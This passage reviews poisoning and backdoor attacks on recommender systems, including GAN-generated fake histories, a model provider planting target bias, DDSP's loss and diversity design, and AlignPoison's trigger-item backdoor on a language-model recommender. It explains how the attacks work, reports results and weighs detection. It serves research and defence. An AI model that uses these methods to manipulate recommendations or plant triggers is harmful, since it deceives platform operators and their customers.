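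Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked the pre-training stage of sequential recommenders in *Poisoning Self-supervised Learning Based Sequential Recommendations*. Their attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or parameters and never queries the model, which avoids the hundreds of thousands of requests that model extraction needs.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) writes the fake histories. It consists of a generator $G$, which turns random numbers $z$ into histories, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a history is real. In the standard version, the two train on the same quantity in opposite directions:

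$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is a real history. The discriminator improves at telling the two kinds apart, and the generator improves at producing histories that pass as real. The attacker therefore needs some real histories to start from, perhaps from public reviews.

A generator that perfectly imitated real customers would produce fake histories that don't promote the target item. Wang and colleagues use the target as the label, which ensures that every fake history includes it, according to Zhao and colleagues' 2025 poisoning paper. In next-item prediction, the label is the item to predict, so the target presumably comes last. CL4SRec's crop would then often remove it. But some later models would keep it, such as the one in *Contrastive Learning Method for Sequential Recommendation based on Multi-Intention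 Disentanglement* (2024), which never alters the last item.

Wang and colleagues used what they call a tiny number of fake users to get the target recommended to real users more than a thousand times as often as before. The increase is so large partly because an obscure item is rarely recommended to begin with. If two of the 22,363 customers in the Beauty data saw the target before the attack, a thousandfold increase would show it to about 2,000, or 9%. Wang and colleagues also report that the attack would be hard for platforms to detect and defend against. Zhao and colleagues cite them for a budget of 1%, and for preparing Amazon review data by dropping users and items with fewer than five interactions.

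They conclude that self-supervised learning gives attackers a new way to poison a recommender. But the fake histories could also work through ordinary next-item training if the operator uses the same log for both stages. When Zhao and colleagues re-ran the attack, it put the target in the top ten for an average of 3.2% of users with SASRec, which has no contrastive loss, and 3.3% with CL4SRec. This suggests the contrastive loss adds little to the attack. However, CL4SRec trains on both tasks at once, and a model with a separate pre-training stage might be affected differently.

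### How poison can survive later training

When pre-training and fine-tuning are separate stages, fine-tuning adapts the model through additional training, starting from the parameters that pre-training produced. According to the 2024 survey, this is how the poison passes to the final recommender.

A model with one parameter shows when this works. Let $\theta_0$ be the poisoned value, $\theta^*$ the value that fits the clean data best, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $c$ the curvature of the loss, which says how strongly the clean data constrain the parameter. After $k$ steps of fine-tuning,

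$$\theta_k = \theta^* + (1-\alpha c)^k\,(\theta_0 - \theta^*).$$

After 5,000 steps, 0.7% of the poison's effect remains if $\alpha c$ is 0.001, and 61% remains if it is 0.0001. Poison therefore lasts longest when the learning rate is low, there are few steps, and the clean data contain little information about the poisoned parameter. An obscure target has few real interactions, so the clean data may contain little information about its vector.

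### A provider that plants the bias

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Pre-trained Recommendation*, measured how much of a poisoning attack's effect remains when the model's provider is the attacker. In their setup, a platform with few customers uses a model that the provider trained on a larger log. Neither can see the other's data, but their catalogues contain the same items.

The simpler attack, basic replacement, changes the next-item labels in the provider's training data. When the true next item shares a category with one or more targets, the attack replaces it with one of them with probability $r$, which is 0.5 in the experiments. For example, a real customer's search for running shoes might appear in the training data as ending with the target shoe. Every prefix remains a real history in its original order, so the attacker doesn't have to invent any clicks.

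For their tests, Wu and colleagues split the users in two shopping logs, CIKM and AliEC. They assigned users with at least ten interactions to the provider and the rest to the platform.

| | CIKM | AliEC |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 130,000 | 109,000 |
| Provider's users and clicks | 60,000; 2 million | 98,000; 8.9 million |
| Platform's users and clicks | 31,000; 200,000 | 6,000; 30,000 |

The model was SASRec, and the provider promoted 300 randomly chosen targets. Wu and colleagues do not state the unit of their hit rates, but the numbers fit a percentage averaged over the 300 targets. A list of five can contain at most five of them, so this average can't exceed 5/300, or 1.67%. The highest value they report for lists of five is 1.649. Dividing each value by the maximum gives the share of all top-five places that the targets occupied:

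| Model on the platform | CIKM | AliEC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned, used unchanged | 39% | 47% |
| Poisoned, then fine-tuned | 27% | 38% |

Wu and colleagues describe the gains as several hundredfold. That is right for CIKM, where the unchanged poisoned model raised exposure about 325-fold over the clean pre-trained model, but the increase on AliEC was about 79-fold. More alarmingly, 300 products out of more than 100,000 took at least a quarter of the top five places on both platforms, even after fine-tuning.

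They argue that the attack would escape notice because the poisoned model was still six to eight times as accurate as one trained only on the platform's own data. That is a weak baseline, especially on AliEC, where the platform has fewer clicks than products. Someone who looked at the recommendation lists would probably notice the same products throughout. A careful provider could promote fewer items or lower $r$, but the published results cover only 300 targets and $r = 0.5$.

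### Aiming at one group of users

A provider may want to promote items only to certain people, such as men in CIKM or people aged 20 to 30 in AliEC. Basic replacement can do this by altering only those users' training data. But SASRec takes clicks as input, not age or gender, so it can separate the groups only as far as their click histories differ.

The prompt-enhanced attack uses profiles as well. In prompt-tuning, a small network turns a user's attributes into a few vectors, the prompt, and puts them in front of the history. The platform trains only this small network and leaves the large model unchanged. The attacker can't know which prompts the platform will end up with, so it imitates the process in three steps:

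1. It pre-trains a clean model on its own data.
2. It freezes the model and trains prompts for it, as the platform would.
3. It freezes the prompts and trains the model with basic replacement for the target group.

The model thus learns to recommend the targets when given a prompt typical of that group. The prompt acts as the trigger, as an item in the click history does in some later attacks. The platform's own prompts activate the same behaviour if they resemble the imitation prompts.

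Each cell below gives the targets' share of the top five places, calculated as before, for the chosen group and then for everyone else.

| Attack and use | CIKM | AliEC |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.5%, 0.4% |
| Basic, unchanged | 45%, 14% | 16%, 7% |
| Basic, fine-tuned | 2%, 1% | 16%, 7% |
| Prompt-enhanced, provider's prompts | 86%, 4% | 99%, 2% |
| Prompt-enhanced, platform's prompts | 44%, 4% | 36%, 3% |

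When the platform also used the provider's prompts, almost all the items recommended to people in their twenties on AliEC were targets. When the platform trained its own prompts, the effect fell by about half on CIKM and nearly two thirds on AliEC, but the attack still distinguished the groups much better than basic replacement did.

### Fine-tuning and detection as defences

Wu and colleagues call fine-tuning a relatively good defence, but their results vary widely. In the attack on all users, 70% of the targets' exposure remained after fine-tuning on CIKM and 81% on AliEC. In the basic attack on one group, only 4% remained on CIKM, but all of it remained on AliEC.

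The AliEC results fit the one-parameter model. The platform had 30,000 clicks to correct a model trained on 8.9 million, and Wu and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth of the pre-training learning rate. The CIKM results are harder to explain, since the platform had the same clicks in both attacks. Wu and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

They also tested a detector that a platform can run without the provider's data. The platform trains a small model on its own log and compares how often that model and the pre-trained model recommend each item, in lists of 5, 10, 50 and 100 items. A clustering algorithm then divides the items into normal and suspicious.

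For the attack on all CIKM users, the detector found 40% of the targets, and 56% of the items it flagged were targets. Its combined score (F1) was only 0.467, but the result is useful in practice because the platform could find 120 of the 300 targets by inspecting about 213 products. The same number of products picked at random would usually include one target or none. Against the prompt-enhanced attack with the platform's own prompts, the detector found only about 12 targets on CIKM and none on AliEC. Comparing exposure separately for each age group or gender might work better, because averaging over all users dilutes a bias aimed at a few of them.

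### From a shared model to the platforms that use it

An outsider usually adds only a few fake histories, which stay in the operator's log, where anyone can inspect them. The model provider that Wu and colleagues describe can change up to half of the answers in its training data without registering any accounts. But it has to persuade platforms to adopt its model, and a platform that discovers the bias will know the provider is responsible.

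Wu and colleagues point out that fake users may poison a pre-trained model before its provider distributes it, so even an honest provider can distribute a poisoned model. An attacker like the one in Wang and colleagues' paper could then reach several platforms with one set of fake accounts, none of which would appear in those platforms' own logs. Wu and colleagues did not test this combination, in which the poisoning would be much weaker than poisoning by the provider itself.

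Their test also made it easy for the bias to spread. The provider's and the platform's customers came from the same log and differed mainly in how much they clicked. The provider and the platform also shared a catalogue, which matters more because the platform then receives the target item's vector with the rest of the model. A platform with other products would have to learn new item vectors and might lose the planted preference.

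## Promoting a target without spoiling other recommendations, 2025

An attack that makes a shop's other recommendations much worse, as INFAttack did, may alert the operator. Zhao and colleagues designed DDSP (Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Sequential Poisoning), presented at SIGIR 2025, to promote a target while keeping the items a user likes near the top of the list. They argue that the loss functions earlier attacks use to promote the target also push down items that users like, and that the fake sequences repeat the target too often.

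### How promoting one item lowers others

The surrogate scores item $i$ for user $u$ by multiplying their vectors, $y_{ui} = e_u^\top e_i$. A common attack loss compares the target $T$ with every item in the user's current top K, written $\Gamma_u$:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \sum_u \sum_{i \in \Gamma_u} g(y_{ui} - y_{uT}), \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x/b}} .$$

The function $g$ is close to 1 when the listed item is far ahead of the target and close to 0 when it is far behind, so reducing the loss moves the target up the list. The width $b$ determines how gradual the change is. For one user and one listed item, let $\Delta = y_{ui} - y_{uT}$. A gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ then gives

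$$e_T \leftarrow e_T + \alpha\, g'(\Delta)\, e_u, \qquad e_i \leftarrow e_i - \alpha\, g'(\Delta)\, e_u .$$

Because the slope $g'(\Delta)$ is always positive, each step moves the target towards the user and the listed item away by the same amount. Ordinary training moves items the user really chose towards the user, so the two losses conflict.

Suppose each vector is a single number, with 1 for the user, 1 for a liked item and 0 for the target. With $b = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, one step lowers the liked item to 0.98 and raises the target to 0.02. Further steps keep lowering the liked item and raising the target, though by smaller amounts once the target is well ahead.

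Zhao and colleagues cite *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) for another common loss, which maximises the target's probability among all items in the catalogue. It has the same fault. Each step lowers every other item's score in proportion to its predicted probability, so a user's favourites fall the most.

### What the squared difference does

DDSP uses the squared difference between the scores instead:

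$$L_{\text{atk}} = \sum_u \sum_{i \in \Gamma_u} (y_{ui} - y_{uT})^2 .$$

In the example above, this raises the target but lowers the liked item, although Zhao and colleagues write that it promotes both simultaneously. The slope of the loss is 2 for the liked item and −2 for the target, so one step of 0.1 takes the liked item to 0.8 and the target to 0.2. The liked item falls ten times as far as with the pairwise loss. As long as the user's vector stays fixed, the target gains exactly what the liked item loses, and repeated steps bring both to 0.5.

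The squared difference has two advantages. It stops lowering the liked item's score when the two scores are equal, and raises it again if the target gets ahead. Its slope is also steepest when the target is furthest behind, as an obscure product usually is. At a gap of 5, the slope is 10, compared with 0.007 for the pairwise loss with $b = 1$.

DDSP relies on the ordinary recommendation loss to keep the liked item's score high, so it trains the surrogate on both losses together. Suppose the recommendation loss is the squared distance between the liked item's score and 1. The liked item's score then dips but recovers, and both items end at 1, so joint training promotes the target without lasting harm. But ordinary training also lowers the target's score for the many users who never chose it. If we represent this by adding the square of the target's score to the recommendation loss, the liked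 item ends at 2/3 and the target at 1/3. The two losses therefore still conflict wherever training on the real data lowers the target's score.

A real list also contains several items with different scores, and the squared difference pulls all of those scores towards the target. Without the recommendation loss, every item in the list would end up with the same score.

Equal scores do not make the target similar to the items a user likes. For a user at (1, 0), a liked item at (1, 0) and a target at (1, 5) both score 1. For a user at (0.9, −0.2), whose taste is only slightly different, the liked item scores 0.9 and the target −0.1. DDSP therefore adds a contrastive term that, unlike CL4SRec's, compares the items' own vectors, scaled to length 1:

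$$L_{\text{reg}} = -\sum_{i \in \Gamma_u} \log \frac{\exp(e_T^\top e_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(e_T^\top e_k/\tau)} ,$$

where $k$ runs over the catalogue. This moves the target towards the items on the user's list and away from the rest. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.2, which exaggerates differences in similarity. An item with a similarity of 0.9 to the target counts about 55 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.1.

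The total loss is $L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{atk}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{reg}}$. The weight of 0.01 was the smallest that Zhao and colleagues tried, so a smaller one might work better.

### From the surrogate to the victim

All these calculations apply to the surrogate. The victim model never trains on an attack loss, so the choice of attack loss affects the victim's accuracy only through the fake sequences the surrogate generates.

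The attacker first trains the surrogate normally on public histories. The surrogate then generates one sequence for each fake account, and the attacker retrains it on the real and fake sequences with the total loss above. These two steps repeat until the loss settles, and the attacker injects the last set of sequences. The surrogate gradually comes to favour the target, and its sequences resemble those of customers in a shop that uses such a recommender. A victim model trained on them should pick up some of the same preference.

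The attacker needs no queries to the victim, and joint training avoids the two-level problem. But the procedure never trains a model on the fake data with the ordinary loss alone, as the victim will, so the attacker does not find out during the optimisation how well the sequences work on a recommender trained that way.

### Writing varied sequences

A surrogate that favours the target would recommend it after almost any history. If each recommendation became the next click, the fake sequences would consist largely of the target. Zhao and colleagues expect this repetition to make the sequences look unnatural. The repetition also reduces the attack's reach, because each repeated click replaces an item that the model could have learned to associate with the target.

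*Revisiting Injective Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2022) had already criticised earlier attacks for a lack of diversity, but it was concerned with the range of real users who get the target recommended. DDSP's diversity is within each fake sequence. The program uses autoregressive generation, as Yue and colleagues did for their queries, but scores each possible extension $s$ of the sequence by

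$$r(s) = (1-\lambda)\,\bar{y}(s) + \lambda\,\bar{d}(s).$$

Here $\bar{y}(s)$ is the average score the surrogate gives the items in the sequence, and $\bar{d}(s)$ is the average pairwise distance between their vectors. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between relevance and diversity.

Suppose the sequence contains one item with a score of 0.8. The target scores 0.9 and lies 0.2 away from that item, while a different product scores 0.6 and lies 1.0 away. The target has the higher combined value when $\lambda = 0.1$ (0.785 to 0.73), but the other product does when $\lambda = 0.5$ (0.85 to 0.525). In the experiments, moderate values of $\lambda$ worked best. Very high values scattered the items so widely that the model could not learn which ones went with the target.

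The greedy version of DDSP adds the item with the best immediate score at each step. Beam search keeps several partial sequences and extends all of them. If two openings score 0.8 and 0.7, but their best continuations score 0.75 and 0.85, the greedy version reaches at most 0.75, while a beam of two finds 0.85. Beam search needs more computation because the surrogate must produce a list for every sequence in the beam.

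The published algorithm also excludes items that the sequence already contains, so the target cannot appear twice, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Nothing forces the target to appear at all, so the attack relies on the surrogate recommending it.

The diversity score does not depend on order, since the average distance between pairs is the same however the items are arranged. Order enters only through the surrogate's list at each step. The score is also unrelated to how varied real histories are. An ordinary customer may buy four shampoos in a row, and a fake history spread over the whole catalogue might stand out more than one like that. Zhao and colleagues say that diversity makes the sequences more authentic, but they do not compare the diversity of their sequences with that of real ones.

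### The attacks on SASRec and CL4SRec

Zhao and colleagues tested DDSP on three sets of Amazon reviews: Beauty, Sports and Toys. The surrogate was a SASRec model trained on 10% of the real interactions, and the victims were SASRec and CL4SRec. On each dataset they promoted one unpopular item by adding 1% as many fake users as real ones, with histories of average length. For Beauty, this means about 224 accounts with nine clicks each, or about 2,000 clicks. Yue and colleagues used ten times as many clicks on their version of Beauty, but divided them among 25 targets.

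The other attacks in the comparison include a "bandwagon" attack, which pairs the target with popular items, and CLeaR, a 2024 attack on recommenders with a contrastive loss that ignores the order of clicks. SSL-attack is the generative adversarial network from *Poisoning Self-supervised Learning Based Sequential Recommendations*. Each cell below gives the target's HR@10, then the HR@10 of users' true next items, which measures the model's accuracy. Both are percentages averaged over five runs.

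| Victim, dataset | No attack | Bandwagon | CLeaR | SSL-attack | DDSP, greedy | DDSP, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, Beauty | 0.01, 7.70 | 0.03, 7.42 | 3.51, 7.27 | 2.45, 7.11 | 4.04, 7.44 | 4.29, 7.32 |
| SASRec, Sports | 0.03, 3.68 | 0.04, 3.57 | 2.98, 3.48 | 2.87, 3.59 | 5.46, 3.63 | 5.94, 3.55 |
| SASRec, Toys | 0.02, 8.33 | 0.08, 8.15 | 2.26, 8.13 | 4.30, 8.25 | 4.40, 8.25 | 4.66, 8.17 |
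| CL4SRec, Beauty | 0.00, 7.56 | 0.06, 7.20 | 0.34, 7.24 | 2.67, 3.72 | 3.03, 7.42 | 3.17, 7.33 |
| CL4SRec, Sports | 0.06, 3.69 | 0.09, 3.59 | 1.85, 3.65 | 3.27, 3.62 | 4.02, 3.68 | 4.07, 3.64 |
| CL4SRec, Toys | 0.05, 8.27 | 0.03, 8.06 | 1.97, 7.97 | 4.06, 7.97 | 4.02, 8.08 | 4.32, 8.00 |

The accuracy figures are far too low for a ranking against 100 random items, so they must come from ranking the full catalogue. The target therefore gained places in lists that customers would actually see. On Beauty, beam search increased the number of customers with the target in their lists from about two to about 960, out of 22,363.

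DDSP with beam search has the highest HR@10 for the target in all six tests. On Toys, SSL-attack puts the target in more top-20 lists, reaching 8.05% of SASRec's users and 7.27% of CL4SRec's, compared with 7.30% and 6.77% for DDSP with beam search. DDSP still has the higher NDCG@20 in both cases because it places the target nearer the top.

The attack's lead is biggest on Sports, where it gets nearly twice the exposure of the next best attack on SASRec. But each dataset has only one target item, and some products are easier to promote than others, so the differences between datasets may be due more to the three chosen products than to the shops.

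SASRec is a favourable victim because the surrogate has the same architecture. The average for beam search fell from 5.0% on SASRec to 3.9% on CL4SRec. Zhao and colleagues describe CL4SRec as structurally distinct, but it differs from SASRec mainly in its contrastive loss. A recurrent model or BERT4Rec would have been a harder test. CLeaR fell much more between the two victims, from 3.51% to 0.34% on Beauty, although it was designed with contrastive recommenders in mind.

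### Is lost accuracy a useful warning?

Zhao and colleagues judge stealth by how much accuracy the recommender loses, and they did not run a detector. They say DDSP affects accuracy least. Results for the greedy version mostly support this, with accuracy highest or tied for highest in five of the six tests. With beam search, DDSP promotes the target better but leaves accuracy lower. For example, with SASRec on Beauty, accuracy is 7.32% under DDSP with beam search and 7.42% under the simpler bandwagon attack.

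Averaged over the six tests, the greedy version reduced accuracy by 1.7% of its original value and beam search reduced it by 3.0%, while beam search gave the target only about 6% more exposure. The greedy version is probably better for an attacker who wants to preserve accuracy. The choice matters less if accuracy is measured by NDCG@10, which also accounts for rank, because the two versions have almost the same score.

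The conflict between attack and recommendation losses explains little of the damage. Zhao and colleagues also tested a random attack, which mixes the target with random items and uses no attack loss. It hardly promoted the target, but it reduced accuracy by an average of 4.5%, more than either version of DDSP did. Accuracy fell by 3.7% under CLeaR and 3.1% under the bandwagon attack.

The target also displaces few items that users want. In the SASRec test on Beauty, the model lost about 85 correct recommendations under the beam search attack. When the target enters a list of ten, it pushes out only the tenth item, which is the user's true next choice between 0.3% and 0.8% of the time, judging by the clean model's hit rates for lists of 10 and 20. Putting the target in 960 lists should therefore displace only about three to seven correct recommendations. The rest of the loss must have another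 cause, such as implausible fake histories disturbing what the model learns about other items. Some may also be chance variation between training runs. The published averages come without spreads, and beam search and the bandwagon attack differ by only 22 customers in this test.

SSL-attack halved CL4SRec's accuracy on Beauty from 7.56% to 3.72%, which any operator who measures accuracy would notice. In the other five tests, it reduced accuracy by an average of only 3.3%. This suggests that something went wrong in training on Beauty, but Zhao and colleagues do not explain the result.

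For the other attacks, a change in accuracy is a poor sign of poisoning. An operator has no clean model trained on the same real data to compare against, as an experimenter does, and sees only that accuracy has changed since the last retraining. New products, a sale or the end of the holidays could easily change it by 3%.

The target's exposure is a much clearer sign of an attack. If SASRec spread its recommendations evenly over the 12,101 items in Beauty, each would appear in about 18 lists of ten. The attack raises an obscure product from two lists to about 960. The target's clicks may also jump in the log. If every fake sequence contains the target once, it gains 224 clicks, while the average product has 16. A genuine bestseller can rise as fast, so neither sign proves an attack, but the operator can use either one to identify the product and the accounts that clicked on it.

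### Which parts of DDSP matter

Zhao and colleagues removed the contrastive term and the diversity step from the greedy version. The table gives the target's HR@10 in per cent.

| Victim, dataset | Squared difference only | With contrastive term | Complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, Beauty | 3.03 | 3.34 | 4.04 |
| SASRec, Sports | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.46 |
| SASRec, Toys | 4.06 | 4.10 | 4.02 |
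| CL4SRec, Beauty | 1.98 | 2.89 | 3.03 |
| CL4SRec, Sports | 3.32 | 3.31 | 4.02 |
| CL4SRec, Toys | 3.88 | 3.77 | 4.02 |

On average, the squared difference alone achieves 80% of the complete attack's exposure. The contrastive term and the diversity step each add about 0.4 percentage points, though not on every dataset. For SASRec on Toys, the complete attack appears slightly weaker, at 4.02%, than the version with only the squared difference. But the main results give 4.40% for the same attack, and with that figure the diversity step helps there too.

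Neither addition consistently affected accuracy. All three versions reduced it by about 2% on average, so the squared difference alone preserved accuracy about as well as the complete attack.

Zhao and colleagues compared the squared difference with a loss that only requires the target to outscore the last item on the list, and the squared difference did better on both exposure and accuracy. They did not test it against the pairwise loss, so the result doesn't establish which of those two is better. As they point out, the loss they did test is easy to satisfy, since the target only has to reach last place. The difference in exposure may therefore come from how strongly each loss promotes the target, not from the conflict with liked items.

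They also plotted ten Beauty users together with the target and the users' true next items. CLeaR brought the users close to the target but left them farther from their true next items, while DDSP kept them near both. The plot is weak evidence even for those ten users, because it uses t-SNE, which reduces the vectors to two dimensions and does not reliably preserve distances.

The ablation also does not isolate the effect of item order. Removing the diversity step changes which items appear with the target, which could affect even a model that ignores order. Shuffling the finished sequences and retraining the victim model would have separated the two effects.

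### DDSP against recommenders that ignore order

Two groups used DDSP as a comparison for new attacks in 2026. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to generative recommenders to test AlignPoison. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues attacked five recommenders that ignore the order of interactions. They promoted five random targets with 1% fake users and repeated each test ten times with different targets and starting points.

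DDSP had a higher hit rate than CLeaR against all five recommenders on both MovieLens-1M and Gowalla, a log of visits to places. But the lead averaged only about 4%, and in nine of the ten comparisons it was smaller than the reported variation between runs. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, DDSP with beam search had twice CLeaR's average exposure. DADA, an older attack that focuses on easily influenced users while covering different groups of them, beat DDSP in six of the ten comparisons.

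These results fit the idea that DDSP gets much of its advantage from plausible sequences, which don't help against a model that ignores order. But they are not a clean test, because Xie and colleagues also used a surrogate that ignores order. Their version of DDSP therefore presumably kept its loss function but could not generate sequences one predicted item at a time. The datasets and targets also differed.

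Xie and colleagues argue that attacks like DDSP fit their fake data too closely to one surrogate. They shift the surrogate's parameters slightly in the direction that most weakens the attack, then improve the fake data against the shifted surrogate. This raised DDSP's hit rate in lists of 20 from 5.1% to 6.6% against LightGCN, a graph-based recommender, on MovieLens-1M. The rate without an attack was 4.2%, so the extra step nearly tripled DDSP's gain. This suggests that a better match between surrogate and victim could matter more than the choice between DDSP and CLeaR. Nobody appears to have tried the extra step on a sequential recommender.

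## Generative recommenders and trigger-conditioned poisoning, 2026

SASRec, like most of the victim models so far, gives each item its own vector and ranks items by their scores. A generative recommender instead writes out the next item's identifier one token at a time, as a language model writes a sentence. This identifier, called a semantic ID, is a short series of tokens derived from the item's description. AlignPoison, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, appears to be the only poisoning attack tested on a recommender with semantic IDs. It links the target item to a popular trigger item, so that the recommender suggests the target to people who have just looked at the trigger.

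### How an item becomes a series of tokens

*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta et al., 2023) introduced the approach with a system called TIGER. A text encoder turns an item's title, price, brand and category into a vector, and a second network shortens it. TIGER then encodes the shortened vector in three rounds, each with its own codebook of 256 vectors. In the first round, it picks the codebook vector nearest to the item's vector. In each later round, it picks the one nearest to the remainder after subtracting the earlier picks. The positions of the three chosen vectors in their codebooks form the semantic ID.

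Suppose the codebooks contain single numbers instead of vectors, and are (0, 5, 10), (−2, 0, 2) and (−0.4, 0, 0.4). For an item at 7.3, the closest entry in the first codebook is 5, which leaves 2.3. The closest entry to 2.3 in the second is 2, which leaves 0.3, and the closest to 0.3 in the third is 0.4. The ID records the positions of these entries, so it is (2, 3, 3). An item at 6.9 gets 5, 2 and 0, so its ID is (2, 3, 2). Items with similar descriptions therefore tend to share their first tokens. In one dataset Zhang and colleagues used to test AlignPoison, a digital angle gauge has the ID (104, 196, 253) and a digital caliper has (104, 186, 66). If two items have the same three tokens, TIGER adds a fourth to distinguish them.

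The recommender reads a history as one long series of tokens and predicts the tokens of the next item in turn. If the target $T$ has the tokens $c_1, c_2, c_3$ and $H$ is the history, then

$$P(T \mid H) = P(c_1 \mid H)\;P(c_2 \mid H, c_1)\;P(c_3 \mid H, c_1, c_2).$$

Calculating this for every item would be slow, so the recommender uses beam search, as DDSP did for its fake sequences, and keeps only the most probable partial IDs after each token. Dropping a partial ID rules out every item whose ID begins with it, which removes many good recommendations. *Understanding Semantic IDs* (Wang and Li, 2026) examined users' true next items that a separate recommender had ranked in its top ten. Only 29.9% of them were still available in TIGER after the third token.

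### What changes for an attacker

A fake history now trains tokens that many items share. With 256 possible first tokens and a catalogue of about 3,700 items, each first token is shared by 14 items on average. An obscure target therefore starts with tokens that the model has already learned from real clicks on similar products. But the attacker's fake histories also promote those products, including competitors' versions of the target.

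The first token matters most if the beam search is likely to drop the target. Suppose the target's three tokens have probabilities of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5 after some history. Raising the last to 1 would only double the target's overall probability, and would not help if the search had already dropped the first token. Raising the first to 0.1 would multiply the overall probability by 100.

An attacker's obvious choice is still to plant fake sequences in which the target item directly follows the user's last item. *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorted test cases by whether the step from the user's last item to the true next item had already occurred in the training data. The table shows NDCG@10 for the true next items on the Beauty dataset.

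| Step from last item to next item | SASRec | TIGER |
|---|---|---|
| Occurred in training | 0.379 | 0.246 |
| Occurred only in reverse | 0.077 | 0.116 |
| All steps that did not occur but that the model could infer from others | 0.013 | 0.021 |

SASRec and TIGER both do far better on steps they have seen, though part of the difference must be because such steps tend to join popular or closely related items. SASRec is clearly better than TIGER on these steps, and it had a similar advantage on the Sports and Yelp data, but the two models were closer on four other datasets. This suggests that a generative recommender may sometimes learn a planted step less readily than SASRec does. TIGER also seems somewhat less sensitive to order, since it benefits more than SASRec from a step seen only in reverse.

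TIGER does better on most unseen steps, and Ding and colleagues attribute much of this to its tokens. Even if nobody in the training data went from the caliper to a certain clamp, people may have gone from another item whose first token is 104 to another item that shares the clamp's first token. A planted step could likewise affect recommendations for visitors who looked at something similar to the trigger.

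Sellers also have some influence on the IDs because they write the descriptions. Wang and Li changed only the order of the fields in each description, such as putting the title before the details. On average, across eight ways of constructing IDs and three datasets, 38.4% of items got a different ID. However, a seller could not easily choose the new ID, and the operator decides when to recompute IDs. Zhang and colleagues rule out such changes, so their attacker can only add histories.

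### Triggers in titles, profiles and histories

A backdoor attack works only when a trigger is present. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) puts the trigger in an item's title. Fake users choose items whose titles contain an odd string such as "5v", so that a recommender built on a language model learns to pick any item with that string. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the recommender picked the marked item in nearly every test. The test was easier than ranking a whole catalogue, because the model chose from a pool of candidates that included the marked item. An insider could sell the string to several retailers, but anyone reading the titles could also find it.

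In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use another item as the trigger. They promote an item that is easier to promote than the target and make the two appear together in fake profiles. On Amazon's book data, fake users equal to 0.1% of the real ones put the target in the top 20 for 1.14% of users of one recommender, while the closest comparable attack achieved nothing. The three recommenders they attacked ignore the order of interactions, so the trigger works through co-occurrence alone.

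AlignPoison also uses an item as the trigger, but its position matters. Each fake history consists of a prefix $Q$ of one or two items, then the trigger $I$, then the target $T$. The attacker hopes the model will then recommend $T$ after any real history ending in $I$. In a published example, the trigger is a digital caliper and the target is a metal hose clamp. For a visitor who had looked at cutting oil, an angle gauge and the caliper, the attack moved the clamp from outside the model's 50 recommendations to first place.

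### How AlignPoison chooses the prefixes

The attacker can submit any history, see the recommended items and browse the catalogue, but has no real histories and cannot see how the operator turns items into tokens. The method starts from the number of real people a fake history might affect. The probability that a real history ends in $Q$ followed by $I$ is

$$\mu(Q, I) = \nu(Q)\;p(I \mid Q),$$

where $\nu(Q)$ is the probability of finding $Q$ just before the last item, and $p(I \mid Q)$ the probability that the trigger comes next. The attacker can observe neither, so AlignPoison replaces each with a signal from the recommender's lists.

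To estimate the popularity of a prefix, the attacker queries the recommender with catalogue items and counts how often each item appears in the returned lists. A prefix's popularity is the geometric mean of its items' shares of all appearances. Shares of 4% and 1%, for example, give 2%. To estimate how well the trigger fits, the attacker submits $Q$ and notes the trigger's rank $r(Q)$. If the trigger isn't on the list, the program discards the prefix. The utility of the others is

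$$U(Q) = \phi(r(Q))^{w_r}\;\mathrm{pop}(Q)^{w_p},$$

where $\phi$ falls as the trigger's rank gets worse, and the weights $w_r$ and $w_p$ set the influence of the two signals.

If the attacker simply maximised the average utility, every fake history would use the single best prefix. AlignPoison adds a reward for variety, the entropy of the distribution multiplied by a temperature $\alpha$. The best share of the budget for each prefix is then

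$$\pi(Q) = \frac{\exp(U(Q)/\alpha)}{\sum_{Q'} \exp(U(Q')/\alpha)} .$$

Suppose only two prefixes are left, with utilities of 0.5 and 0.3. At a temperature of 0.1, the ratio of their exponentials is $e^2$ to 1, so the budget splits 88 to 12. At 0.5, the ratio is $e^{0.4}$ to 1 and the split is 60 to 40. On the Office data, a temperature of 0.5 worked best, and both 0.1 and values of 1 or more did worse.

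This formula is optimal only for the utilities, which estimate how often real users reach a context but not how strongly a fake history changes the model there. Few real users will have one of the injected prefixes just before the trigger, because a catalogue of 3,700 items has over 13 million ordered pairs. The attack therefore has to rely mostly on the model generalising from the injected prefixes to similar ones.

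That may be why the trigger's rank is useful. A prefix after which the clean model already ranks the trigger highly probably resembles the histories of real people who reach it. AlignPoison keeps the fake history plausible until the final step, whereas Yue and colleagues in 2021 filled theirs with items after which the target was rated least likely.

Zhang and colleagues do not publish $\phi$ or the weights, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess the scale of the utilities. The effect of the temperature depends on that scale. For example, if $w_p$ were 1 and $\phi$ never exceeded 1, prefixes with popularities of 1% and 0.1% would have utilities of at most 0.01 and 0.001, and a temperature of 0.5 would divide the budget between them almost equally.

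### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues mainly attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model they had trained first to predict the next item's ID and then with reinforcement learning. They used two sets of Amazon reviews, Industrial and Office, and MicroLens, a log of short videos. They chose targets from the least popular fifth of the catalogue and triggers from the 20 most popular items, with a different trigger for each target.

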